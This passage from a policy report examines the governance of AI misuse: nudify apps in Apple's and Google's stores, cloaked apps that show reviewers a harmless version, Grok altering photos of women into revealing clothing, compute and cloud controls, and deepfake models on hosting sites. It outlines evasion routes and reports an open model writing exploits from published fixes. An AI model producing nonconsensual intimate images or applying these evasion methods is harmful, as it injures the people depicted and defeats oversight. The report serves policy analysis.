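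Reviewers see an app's stated purpose and a sample of its behaviour. For a calculator, that covers nearly everything the app does. But an AI image app may be little more than a form that sends a photo and a request to a model on a server. If its filter fails on one in 50 attempts to undress someone, a reviewer who makes ten attempts has an 18% chance of seeing a failure, and one who makes 100 still has a 13% chance of seeing none. The developer can also change what runs on the server the day after approval without submitting anything new.

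Some developers don't know what their apps can produce. One in Tokyo sold a chat app that passed requests to Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. When researchers showed him that the app had undressed a woman in a test photo, he said he "had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content".

### Nudify apps in both stores

Those researchers work for the Tech Transparency Project, a group that investigates large technology companies. In January 2026 they searched both stores for terms such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested dozens of the top results, along with dozens more apps from a list that CNBC had shared. They uploaded AI-generated pictures of clothed women and asked each app to undress them or put their faces on naked bodies. They used only free features, and if an app had none, they looked at the templates on its home screen.

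Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reports 64 such apps, with 55 on Google Play, 47 in Apple's App Store, and 38 of them in both. People had downloaded the apps 705 million times and spent $117 million in them, according to the analytics firm AppMagic. These totals include downloads and spending for any use of the apps, including ordinary photo editing.

Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps, though the researchers counted 27. It also warned other developers that they risked removal. Apple later restored two of the 28, according to Bonifield (2026). Google removed 31.

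The Tech Transparency Project repeated the count twice, using different methods each time. *Dangerous by Design* covers the April count, and *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) covers the October count.

| | January 2026 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps tested | Top results for "nudify", "undress" and similar terms, plus CNBC's list | Top 10 results for each of 7 terms | Top 15 results for each of 14 terms, using accounts for a 13-year-old |
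| Nudify apps found | 55 Google, 47 Apple | 20 Google, 18 Apple | 135 across both stores |
| Downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Lifetime revenue | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |

The October searches included "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", which bring up mainstream editing tools, so the jump that month doesn't mean the trade grew thirtyfold in six months. The average app in the October count had 41 million downloads, compared with 11 million in January. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes that the tally also includes apps that could only add bikinis or lingerie.

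The share of apps in search results that could undress someone is a better measure of how easily users could find them. In April it was 18 of 46 apps at Apple and 20 of 49 at Google, or about 40% in each store. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown found a higher share among face-swapping apps. In their working paper, 109 of the 155 apps they tested by hand could make fake nudes of real people, and another 16 refused some attempts but not all, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used*.

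### Why apps that broke the rules were listed

The stores' written rules already covered most of this. Google bans apps that "claim to undress people", including those presented as pranks. Many of the apps undressed a test photo at the first plain request, so a reviewer who typed the same request would have seen the result. The difficulty of testing every output therefore doesn't explain the failure.

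One reason these apps were missed is that their descriptions presented them as something else. AI Dress Up, with more than 10 million downloads, offered to show users in different outfits. Its Polish developer said he had never intended it as a nudify app and strengthened the Android version's filters on the day he replied to the researchers. Such an app does what its description promises, so reviewers also have to test for uses the description leaves out.

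Some cases are open to dispute. The makers of Kindroid, a companion chatbot, argued that a bikini picture is not sexual content "under any standard definition". The lawyer for Reface, a face-swapping app with bikini templates, said Google had investigated the app and found it fully compliant. A ban on all such images would also block lawful apps, such as those clothing shops could use to show customers in swimwear.

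The stores had less excuse for the apps they advertised. In January, a search for "nudify" in Apple's store returned an ad for Collart, whose Android version undressed the person in a test photo and then produced pornography from it. In April, Google's store showed ads for an app with a template called "AI remove clothes". Autocomplete in both stores also suggested searches that led to nudify apps.

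By October, both companies were blocking searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake" on the test accounts. This use of their control over ranking takes little effort and stops casual users who search by name. Searches for ordinary terms such as "face swap" still led to the apps.

Commission gives the stores a reason to tolerate these apps. Customers spent $3.9 billion in them, which *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) reports as the amount Apple and Google made. At a commission of 30%, the stores' share would be at most $1.17 billion, much of it probably from ordinary editing. The stores could have earned at most $35 million in commission from the January apps over the apps' lifetimes, not counting any advertising income. Apple's services business takes in more than $100 billion a year, so the commission on dedicated nudify apps is unlikely to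 have influenced Apple much.

The cost of checking is a more likely explanation. The stores would have to pay for closer testing of every app, and they usually lose nothing by missing a nudify app until a journalist or an official finds it. Both companies removed dozens of apps after the January report, and after the April report Apple removed 15 more and Google seven. Commission matters more for a popular general-purpose app, because removing it would also end the income from its lawful users.

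Threats of removal can change what an app does. DreamFace and RemakeFace both produced nudity in January. When the researchers tested them again in April, both were still on Google Play but would produce nothing more revealing than a bikini.

### Apps that show reviewers something else

In November 2026, *WIRED* described a network of apps that better testing at review would not have caught. The apps claimed to offer services such as language lessons or fitness coaching. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the non-profit AI Forensics who took the code apart, on how they work. When someone installs one of the apps, it sends a server details such as the user's language and where the user came from, and the server decides whether to show the explicit version. One trigger appears to be arriving through an advertisement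 on Meta's platforms, so a reviewer who opens the app in the normal way sees only the harmless version.

Bouchaud's team linked 444 apps to the network. On 11 September, 27 were still on Google Play and 21 in the App Store, according to the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*. About nine in ten were therefore gone from the stores, but the network had kept going for around a year by publishing new ones, at times dozens a week.

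Apple said the apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them and that the developers had changed the web content afterwards. It removed 19 of them after *WIRED* supplied the web domains involved, as AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) also reported. Gangwar's *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (2026) says investigators traced the apps to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong.

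Apple had already updated its guidelines on 16 October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the October findings. The new text names nonconsensual intimate imagery, including AI-generated imagery, and restates the ban on apps that change after approval. Rijo found the rule weaker than Apple's announcement. In the announcement, Apple says apps must "proactively prevent and remove" such images, but the guideline mostly repeats older requirements for filtering, reporting and blocking, and adds penalties for developers who don't fix violations after a warning. Tsai objects that Apple strengthened rules that already prohibited these apps, when its real difficulty is that reviewers can punish a bait-and-switch only after it happens.

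A store could find more of these apps if its reviewers clicked on the apps' advertisements and installed them from there, as a customer would. The reviewers would have a better chance of seeing what buyers see, much as test purchases revealed the spam pharmacies' banks. Bouchaud's team identified more than 84,000 matching advertisements on Meta's platforms since January 2026. Meta can also test the advertisements this way, and its advertising accounts are another control point. It told *WIRED* that it had acted against 11,600 accounts connected to the network and blocked 209 apps from advertising.

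### Grok: a lawful app with a harmful function

Unlike a disguised nudify app, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, has many lawful users to protect. It answers questions and writes text as well as making images. In early January 2026, X users repeatedly told it to alter photos of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear.

On 9 January, senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until X dealt with its policy violations, according to Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app* (2026). They wanted this done immediately, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, but both apps stayed in both stores.

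Grok changed anyway. X first restricted image generation for non-paying users, but subscribers could still use it, as MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026) noted. Later in January, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of people to put them in revealing clothes. When the Tech Transparency Project tested Grok's own apps in April, the apps refused to undress the women in the test photos.

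It is hard to know how much the threat of removal contributed. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California had opened investigations, and Indonesia had blocked Grok. Any of these could have persuaded X to act.

Removing X would have taken a social network away from its lawful users, including people who had never used the image tool, and Grok would still have worked in a web browser. Apple's guidelines also allow it to keep such an app. The version in force in April allows removal without notice when people use a service "primarily" for pornography or for objectifying real people, which was not true of X as a whole. But a store that removes small apps within days and keeps a large one gives big companies more time to fix the same harm. A deadline for disabling the image tool, with removal only if X missed it, would have been better targeted than immediate removal or no action.

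Even the fix to Grok's own apps didn't reach everyone who used the model. In the same round of tests, the Tokyo developer's chat app produced its topless image while Grok's own app refused. A store can remove such an app, but it can't fix the underlying model, which other apps may also use.

### More apps than reviewers can examine

With AI coding tools, a developer who once needed weeks to build a simple photo editor can now produce many variants of it, and each still needs a review. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each app can examine 48 in an eight-hour day. If submissions double and the number of reviewers stays the same, the store has to halve the time spent on each app, make developers wait, or rely more on software to review apps.

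Waiting for review hurts honest developers as well as dishonest ones. Tsai, a Mac developer, wrote about longer review times in the Mac App Store in March 2026, and in November he complained that legitimate apps get stuck in review while deceptive ones pass. Apple tightened its rules on low-quality apps in June, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). Stricter rules help reviewers reject filler, but someone still has to check each app against them.

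Account fees do little to slow a profitable seller. WonderSnap, one of the apps in the January count, charged $9.99 a week. After a 30% commission the developer keeps about $7, so 15 one-week subscriptions would pay for a new Apple account. Identity checks matter more because they can stop an expelled developer from returning under another name. A weekly limit on new apps, like Amazon's limit on new books, would also hinder a network that publishes dozens a week, but only if the store could tell that the network's accounts belonged together.

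### Legal duties on stores

China has made AI disclosure part of app review. Under its labelling measures, in force since September 2025, a store must ask developers whether their app generates content with AI and, if it does, check their materials on how they label that content. Reviewers can do this because it requires checking documents rather than predicting outputs. However, the rule does little about developers who lie, and labelling a fake nude doesn't undo the harm it causes.

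In the United States, Utah and Texas passed laws in 2025 that require app stores to verify users' ages and obtain a parent's consent before a child downloads an app. A federal judge blocked the Texas law that December, shortly before it was due to take effect, ruling that it probably violated the right to free speech. He compared the law to one requiring every bookshop to check every customer's age at the door. Texas appealed the ruling.

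Checking ages would not have solved the problem the October study found. Apple and Google already had a stated age of 13 for all four test accounts, and parental controls limited two of them to apps rated suitable for that age. All four could still download dozens of nudify apps, because the ratings are based on developers' own descriptions. DreamFace, for example, was rated 9 and up at Apple in January, so a parent asked to approve it would have seen nothing wrong. An age-verification law therefore needs someone to check the ratings too.

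San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, took a narrower approach in July 2026. He sent letters demanding that Apple remove eight named apps and Google remove five, as reported in TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify* (2026) and Tate's *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (2026). Apple soon removed several, according to Pal's *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (2026). Once an app is named, the store can hardly claim it didn't know about it, and naming specific apps puts few lawful ones at risk. But officials have to find each app first, and a seller with cheap software can replace it.

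Britain's ban on supplying nudification tools gives stores a clearer standard than Apple's prohibition on "just plain creepy" content. The US Take It Down Act deals with nudified images after someone publishes them.

### Ways round a store

Removing an app from a store prevents new downloads but doesn't delete it from phones that already have it. In October, apps that Apple and Google had removed still worked on the researchers' test phones. New customers can use a nudify website instead, and Android users can also install an app directly from a file.

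The European Union and Japan have opened iPhones to apps from rival stores, and the EU also to apps from developers' own websites. Apple still checks these apps in a process called notarization, but applies only some of its App Store rules. In the April 2026 version of the guidelines, the ban on hidden features covered notarized apps but the ban on pornography did not. A rival store could therefore carry an openly sexual app that Apple would reject from its own store, while Apple could still block a nudify tool disguised as a language course. Since October, Apple has also said it will keep apps that facilitate child exploitation or human trafficking out of these other channels.

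That arrangement partly answers the objection to letting two companies decide what software people may use. Adults can get lawful apps that Apple finds distasteful, and Apple still checks apps for deception. But the rival store or the law then has to stop a nudify app that is honest about its purpose.

Where Apple's store has no rival, a government can use Apple's control over apps for its own ends. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents, after a demand from the Justice Department. Bonifield contrasts that quick removal with how slowly the stores acted against nudify apps. Being able to remove abusive apps quickly also makes a store useful to officials who want to suppress lawful ones.

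Vague rules add to the risk. Phillip Shoemaker, who once ran Apple's App Review, says he deliberately wrote the guidelines to be vague so that reviewers could judge new kinds of app and dishonest developers couldn't argue their way around the wording. In posts that Tsai quotes, he now warns that this vagueness has become a trap. He describes an AI photo developer whose account Apple closed for misleading behaviour, with a letter that didn't specify an app, date or screenshot. He says a separate fraud team made such decisions when he ran App Review, but that since about mid-2026 the reviewers who handle a developer's repeated submissions have also been closing accounts.

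Shoemaker no longer sees Apple's internal evidence, and his examples can't show how many of the closures are mistaken. But Apple could tell an expelled developer which app and behaviour it objected to without revealing much, because a developer who hid a nudify tool already knows what they hid.

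## Computing power and access to models

Apple can remove an app that generates fake nude images of people, but it can't change the model behind the app. Three kinds of company earlier in the supply chain control models. Chip makers and exporters decide who can own the hardware, and cloud providers decide who can rent it. Model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run the models themselves and decide who can have an account.

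A chip maker sees an order, a cloud provider sees how heavily a customer uses its rented machines, and a model provider sees each request and answer.

### Why computing power looked governable

Training a model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power ("compute"). In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that four properties make compute the easiest of these to control.

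Computing power is detectable, because training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, usually in one place. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is quantifiable, because a regulator can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, its supply depends on very few companies. Nvidia designed over 90% of the graphics chips used in data centres, the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips in 2020, and only ASML made the machines that TSMC used to print the most advanced ones.

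Data and algorithms are much harder to control, because anyone who has a copy can make another. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict RSA, a well-known encryption algorithm.

A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the image doesn't show what the chips inside are used for. Most large data centres contain mainly general-purpose computers, and only the owner can say which customers are training AI models.

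Sastry and colleagues argue that oversight cannot focus only on how people use models. Some models could do harm far out of proportion to how much they are used, for example by designing a pathogen that someone then shares. Regulators would also struggle to find every copy of a model once it was stolen or released. Sastry and colleagues limit their argument to severe risks from the most capable models, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing from controls.

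### Training a frontier model and running a cheap one

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, typically additions or multiplications. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimated that such a run would occupy about 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days. Few organisations can train a model on this scale, and their suppliers would notice if they did.

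Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it. As a rule of thumb, a language model needs two operations per parameter for each token it processes. An open-weight model with 8 billion parameters could write 100,000 messages of 300 tokens each with about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The reporting threshold is roughly 200 million times higher. A limit on computing power low enough to stop this job would also stop almost every lawful use of AI.

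Together, users consume a great deal of computing power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Nvidia that 80 to 90% of AI computing was used to run models, so a regulator could still find the largest services. But they concede that controls on compute work less well against small deployments, especially when anyone can download the model. Engineers can compress a large model to run on more modest hardware, and a little extra training can make a model less safe.

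### How a capability spreads

The cost of training a model to a given standard also falls over time, as the cost of running one does. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, express this as

performance = f_a(f_h(i)),

where i is the money spent on computing for training, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a.

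Pilz and colleagues report that the number of operations a dollar buys doubled about every two years, while the number needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these rates imply that the cost of reaching that score fell about 3.6-fold a year, or 160-fold over four years. The cost of training one image classifier fell by a similar amount, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

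Suppose a new capability costs $100 million to train this year, and costs keep falling at the same rate. A developer with $10 million could reproduce it in about 22 months, and one with $1 million in just over three and a half years. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A developer that keeps spending $100 million can train a model next year that would have cost about $360 million this year. They call this the performance effect. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach each new capability first, while older ones spread to developers with smaller budgets.

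This gives regulators a reason to watch the few largest developers, because new dangers are likely to appear in their models first. These developers' advantage in any particular capability is temporary, and it disappears where extra performance stops being useful. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains almost nothing by improving on it. Beyond a certain quality, the same is probably true of filler books and routine spam.

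Lennart Heim is an author of all three works on compute, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Pilz and colleagues identify a large exception to their own framework. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, everyone else can use the model without paying to train it, and the developer can't take the parameters back.

### What a cloud provider can see

Most AI developers rent at least some of their chips. Heim and colleagues examined providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers to find out what they know about the computing jobs their customers run.

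| Information | Examples | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, payment card, internet address | Often, by giving false details |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours used | Hardly at all |
| Measurements of the cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | Partly, probably at some cost in speed |
| Measurements of each machine | How busy its chips and memory are | Partly, probably at some cost in speed |
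| Contents of the job | Code, data, model settings | No need, because providers don't normally look |

A computing provider can rule out a very large training run from a customer's bill alone. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run at the 10²⁶ threshold takes 5.4 million chip-days on H100s. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for a month uses 30,000 chip-days, less than 1% of that.

Other measurements help identify the type of job. Training a frontier model keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic among them and little to the outside world. In one set of experiments, software used such measurements to tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that the experiments took place in more controlled conditions than those of a commercial data centre, and that a 5% error rate may still be too high. If a provider had 1,000 large jobs, ten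 of them reportable, that rate would produce about 50 false alarms and nine or ten correct ones.

A provider can't tell a sound health guide from a fraudulent one, or a newsletter from a phishing campaign, by the computing power they use, because the same model writes all of them and puts the same load on the chips. The provider would have to read its customers' data, which may include medical records and trade secrets. Providers generally promise not to do that unless the law requires it or they need to keep the system working.

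Confidential computing may eventually offer a compromise. It would use features in a chip to let a customer prove one fact about a job, such as that it included a required safety test, without revealing anything else. Developers have not yet fully tested this in commercial use, and a fraudster has no reason to volunteer such proof.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do in the enforcement of money-laundering rules. Their proposal would work roughly as follows:

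1. The provider lists the hardware it offers that is powerful enough to train a frontier model efficiently.
2. It verifies the identity of anyone who wants to rent that hardware, including who ultimately owns the company.
3. The customer declares what it intends to run.
4. The provider compares the declaration with its own measurements.
5. It investigates mismatches, reports serious ones to the government and, where the rules require it, cuts the customer off.

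The checks would affect few customers, so a provider could investigate each one closely and the burden on lawful users would stay low. But a developer could avoid them by splitting a training run among several providers, as criminals split bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Heim and colleagues suggest measuring how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total, and standardising reports so that regulators can combine them.

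Some of the largest AI developers also own their data centres or have close ties to a cloud company, so Google, for example, would be checking itself. Heim and colleagues say the duties must cover a company's internal use too, though a regulator would then depend on the company to report on itself. Strict rules in one country could also send customers to another. The reports would be a valuable target for spies because they would show which companies were building what.

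In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a broader scheme. According to the National Law Review, the scheme would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. It would also have let the department restrict access for particular foreigners or countries. The identity checks would have covered all foreign customers, however little they rented.

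The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that good security practices would work better than identity checks, and supported programmes to deter abuse of cloud services instead. This argument has some merit, because a criminal can open an account under a false name, as Michael Smith did with his streaming accounts, but abuse may show in how the account is used.

The proposal appears to have stalled. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no further action after the public comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* lists it as neither enacted nor finalised. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the two orders the proposal was based on.

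### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Under American export controls, exporters already needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, as guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export control agency, confirms. But the agency had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that exporters could not sell it without a licence.

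Sastry and colleagues discussed an international registry that would record every transfer of an advanced chip. A registry could help trace smuggled chips, but it would miss a shift to renting chips, because a rented chip stays where it is.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Exporters of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that later starts serving such customers also needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one or face future export restrictions. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil,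 where the agency sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt from this last requirement.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, which makes it harder to evade the limit by splitting a customer's work across sites.

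A cluster of 760 H100s would need almost 20 years to complete a training run at the 10²⁶ threshold. The rule therefore covers clusters much smaller than frontier training requires, and the agency says it also wants to prevent certain foreign companies from running advanced models. The rule was never meant to stop people from generating spam, which takes only a chip or two.

The rule requires data centres to find out who owns a customer, which is easier than judging what the customer is doing. But a Chinese company with a harmless project faces the same licence requirement as one that works for the army, unless the project falls under an exemption for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops. That exemption depends on what the customer runs, so a data centre will have to rely on what the customer declares and on measurements like those Heim and colleagues describe.

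Companies will probably look for ways around the rule, such as using owners whose links to China are hard to trace. The agency has warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Some members of Congress also want to put the restriction in a statute. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

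### Accounts with a model provider

Model providers have information that chip makers and cloud companies lack. They can train a model to refuse certain requests, run software that checks requests and answers, look for patterns across an account's history, and close accounts that break the rules.

Closing an account helps only if a new one is hard to get. An identity check can make usable accounts too expensive for a spammer who has to replace them often. But the spammer can make accounts last longer by dividing requests among many of them so that none looks suspicious, much as Smith spread his plays across many songs.

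Model providers can also raise a spammer's costs only up to a point. Once an account costs more than running an open-weight model, the spammer will switch. Identity checks for every user are therefore not worth the burden, because all lawful users would have to show their documents while many abusers switched to open-weight models.

Checks make more sense for uses where the best models can do something that open-weight models can't. A provider could leave ordinary writing open to everyone but require proof of identity and a legitimate purpose from anyone who wants help exploiting software flaws or working with dangerous pathogens. A hospital's security team could pass easily, but an independent researcher with no employer to vouch for them might fail, even though independent researchers find many of the flaws that software companies fix.

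### The staged release of Claude Mythos

A provider can also give a small group access to a new model before releasing it to everyone. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of what it described as a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software.

Outside evidence partly supported Anthropic's caution. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concluded that Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear whether Mythos was much better in practice at finding flaws.

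On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Wrongly flagging a request does less harm this way than with a ban or a refusal, because a programmer whose honest question resembles an attack still gets an answer, though a worse one, and keeps the account.

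For roughly two months, Anthropic decided which organisations could use the model to defend themselves, and the rest had to wait. Anthropic restricted the model by choice, and a competitor with a similar model could have sold it immediately.

### Open-weight models and the value of a lag

Model providers' controls last only until someone publishes a comparable open-weight model. Estimates of how long that takes differ:

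- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one was about six months behind.
- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index of overall capability.
- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret.
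- For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the lag at six to seven months.

The gap between public and secret tests suggests that some open-weight models do better on familiar questions than on new ones, so their lag may be longer than public tests show. Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that companies have built but not released. Someone with early access to such a model has a head start of more than three months.

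Upstream controls can still apply to open-weight models. The largest ones need more hardware than most people own, so many users rent it. If a hosting company runs the model as a service, it can monitor requests much as OpenAI or Anthropic can. If it only rents out the chips, it sees little more than power use and traffic. People who run smaller models on a home computer need neither kind of company.

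The lag does not prevent misuse that older models already make possible, such as form letters and filler books. For hacking, it gives defenders time to use the better model first, which is the adaptation buffer that Toner describes. How much this helps depends on how fast they can fix flaws. If a company finds 600 flaws through early access and its engineers can fix 100 a month, they need a six-month lead to fix them all before attackers get a similar model. With only three months, half would remain.

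Fixing the flaws protects users only once they receive the fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes an experiment in October 2026 with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's code before the updated version reaches users. The model used those fixes to produce working attacks on the old version, doing so for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Because a published fix can reveal the flaw to attackers, a lag of six months helps less than it seems to, unless software companies also shorten the time between writing a fix and delivering it.

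Defenders may gain even less in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that an attacker may keep the advantage even if defenders have a better model, because a society can't distribute a vaccine as quickly as a software update.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

Anderljung and Hazell made the general case for restricting capabilities in 2023, before most of these measures existed. They would consider limits on who can use a model, what they can use it for, what it may produce, and who can obtain the resources to build one. They also favour tracing outputs back to users and restricting some of the non-AI resources an attacker needs. They call the series of steps that leads to harm the Misuse Chain, and it can be interrupted at each step.

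They concede that restricting a capability may reduce lawful use more than misuse. Their method of comparing the two helps to explain why a provider might withhold a model briefly and then release it with safeguards. Suppose, with invented figures, that lawful use of a new model is worth $10 billion a year and that hackers would use it to do $1 billion of damage. Restricting it to selected organisations prevents 90% of the damage but loses 95% of the lawful value. Their calculation gives

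($1 billion ÷ $10 billion) × (90% ÷ 95%) ≈ 0.09,

far below the 1 at which a restriction breaks even. Releasing the model and sending suspicious requests to a weaker one might prevent 70% of the damage and lose 0.5% of the value, for a score of 14. Withholding the model would be the better choice only if the potential damage were above about $47 billion a year.

This calculation treats the damage as fixed, but defenders can reduce it during the delay. Two months of restricted access might seem unjustified by the figures above but still be worthwhile if the selected organisations repaired software that millions of people use. The delay would achieve much less if the organisations with the weakest defences, such as small hospitals and local governments, were not selected and could not install the repairs in time.

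## Misuse that needs neither an audience nor a sale

Spam pharmacies needed customers and Michael Smith needed royalties, so a bank or a licensing body could cut off their income. Some people who misuse AI have nothing to sell or need to succeed only once. The table compares four such cases.

| Misuse | Scale | Money | Audience | Harm from one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake intimate image made at home | Not needed | Not needed | One recipient, or none | Severe for one person |
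| Fraud with a cloned voice | Not needed | The victim has to send it | One listener | Hundreds of dollars to millions |
| State influence operation | Usually needed | Comes from a budget | Needed | Usually small |
| Hacking a company's network | Not needed | Needed for extortion, but not for spying or sabotage | Not needed | Can be very large |

Misuse goes through a bank if it needs money, and usually through a platform if it needs an audience. How much it depends on scale determines whether stopping most attempts is enough.

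### Intimate images made on a home computer

To make a fake nude of a classmate, a person needs a photograph, a model and a computer that can run it. The social network where the photograph appeared records an ordinary visit, and the site that hosts the model records a download. Nobody else has anything to detect until the person shows the image to someone, and if they send it through an encrypted messaging service, the service's operator can't view it.

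The model host is therefore the last company that could notice a problem before the image exists. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models on Civitai, a large model host, that their creators had tagged "Celebrity". Most were small add-ons that make a general image model depict a particular person. Users downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. In a hand-labelled sample from Civitai and Hugging Face, another large host, 96% of the 2,083 models of real people depicted women.

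The study measured the supply of tools, not their use, and a downloaded model might produce thousands of images or none. The researchers generated no images and couldn't count models that people kept private. Making a model took as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

Money explains little of this supply. Creators received about $1,500 in Civitai tips for all 34,439 models, or roughly four cents per model, though some may have earned more elsewhere. Cutting off the tips would have done little to weaken their motive.

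Removing the models has had limited success. After Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, found that mentions of such tools in a thread on the anonymous forum 4chan rose briefly that July and August. They call this possible displacement because they couldn't trace individual users between sites.

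*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) gives stronger evidence that copies survive. Nearly all the models for generating sexual content shared on another 4chan board came from a single archive. Of the models shared on that board, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded.

Bans on models of real people also protect celebrities more than other victims. In the same study, 98.6% of the sexual models built around a specific person depicted female celebrities. General tools can now work from a single photograph, so someone who targets a classmate doesn't need a model of her. Cui, Wu and Zhang identified 24,105 fake sexual images and videos posted to the board over 41 days in early 2026, and 55.8% of them showed people who were not celebrities.

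The study describes this as a large shift from the 4.7% found in earlier studies. But much of the earlier research looked at sites such as MrDeepFakes, which allowed only deepfakes of celebrities, so the two figures don't measure a trend. The software used to identify celebrities was also correct on only 88 of 100 test images. The evidence that private individuals make up a large share of the victims is stronger than the evidence for the size of the change.

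In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish an intimate image, real or fake, without consent. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This rule covers deepfakes and copies of the same image, according to an FTC notice reprinted by Hays Post (2026). The FTC enforces the rule and sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May. In September, it asked people to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

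A victim can use this process without knowing who made the image, but she has to know the image exists. Cui, Wu and Zhang found that images of people who weren't celebrities rarely left the thread where they first appeared, so many victims may never see them. The removal duty also doesn't apply to images that stay in private chats. Medeiros and colleagues found 4chan users moving to encrypted groups, partly because they believed the law didn't apply there. Their data end in November 2025, six months before the duty took effect, so they can't show whether the duty has reduced public posting.

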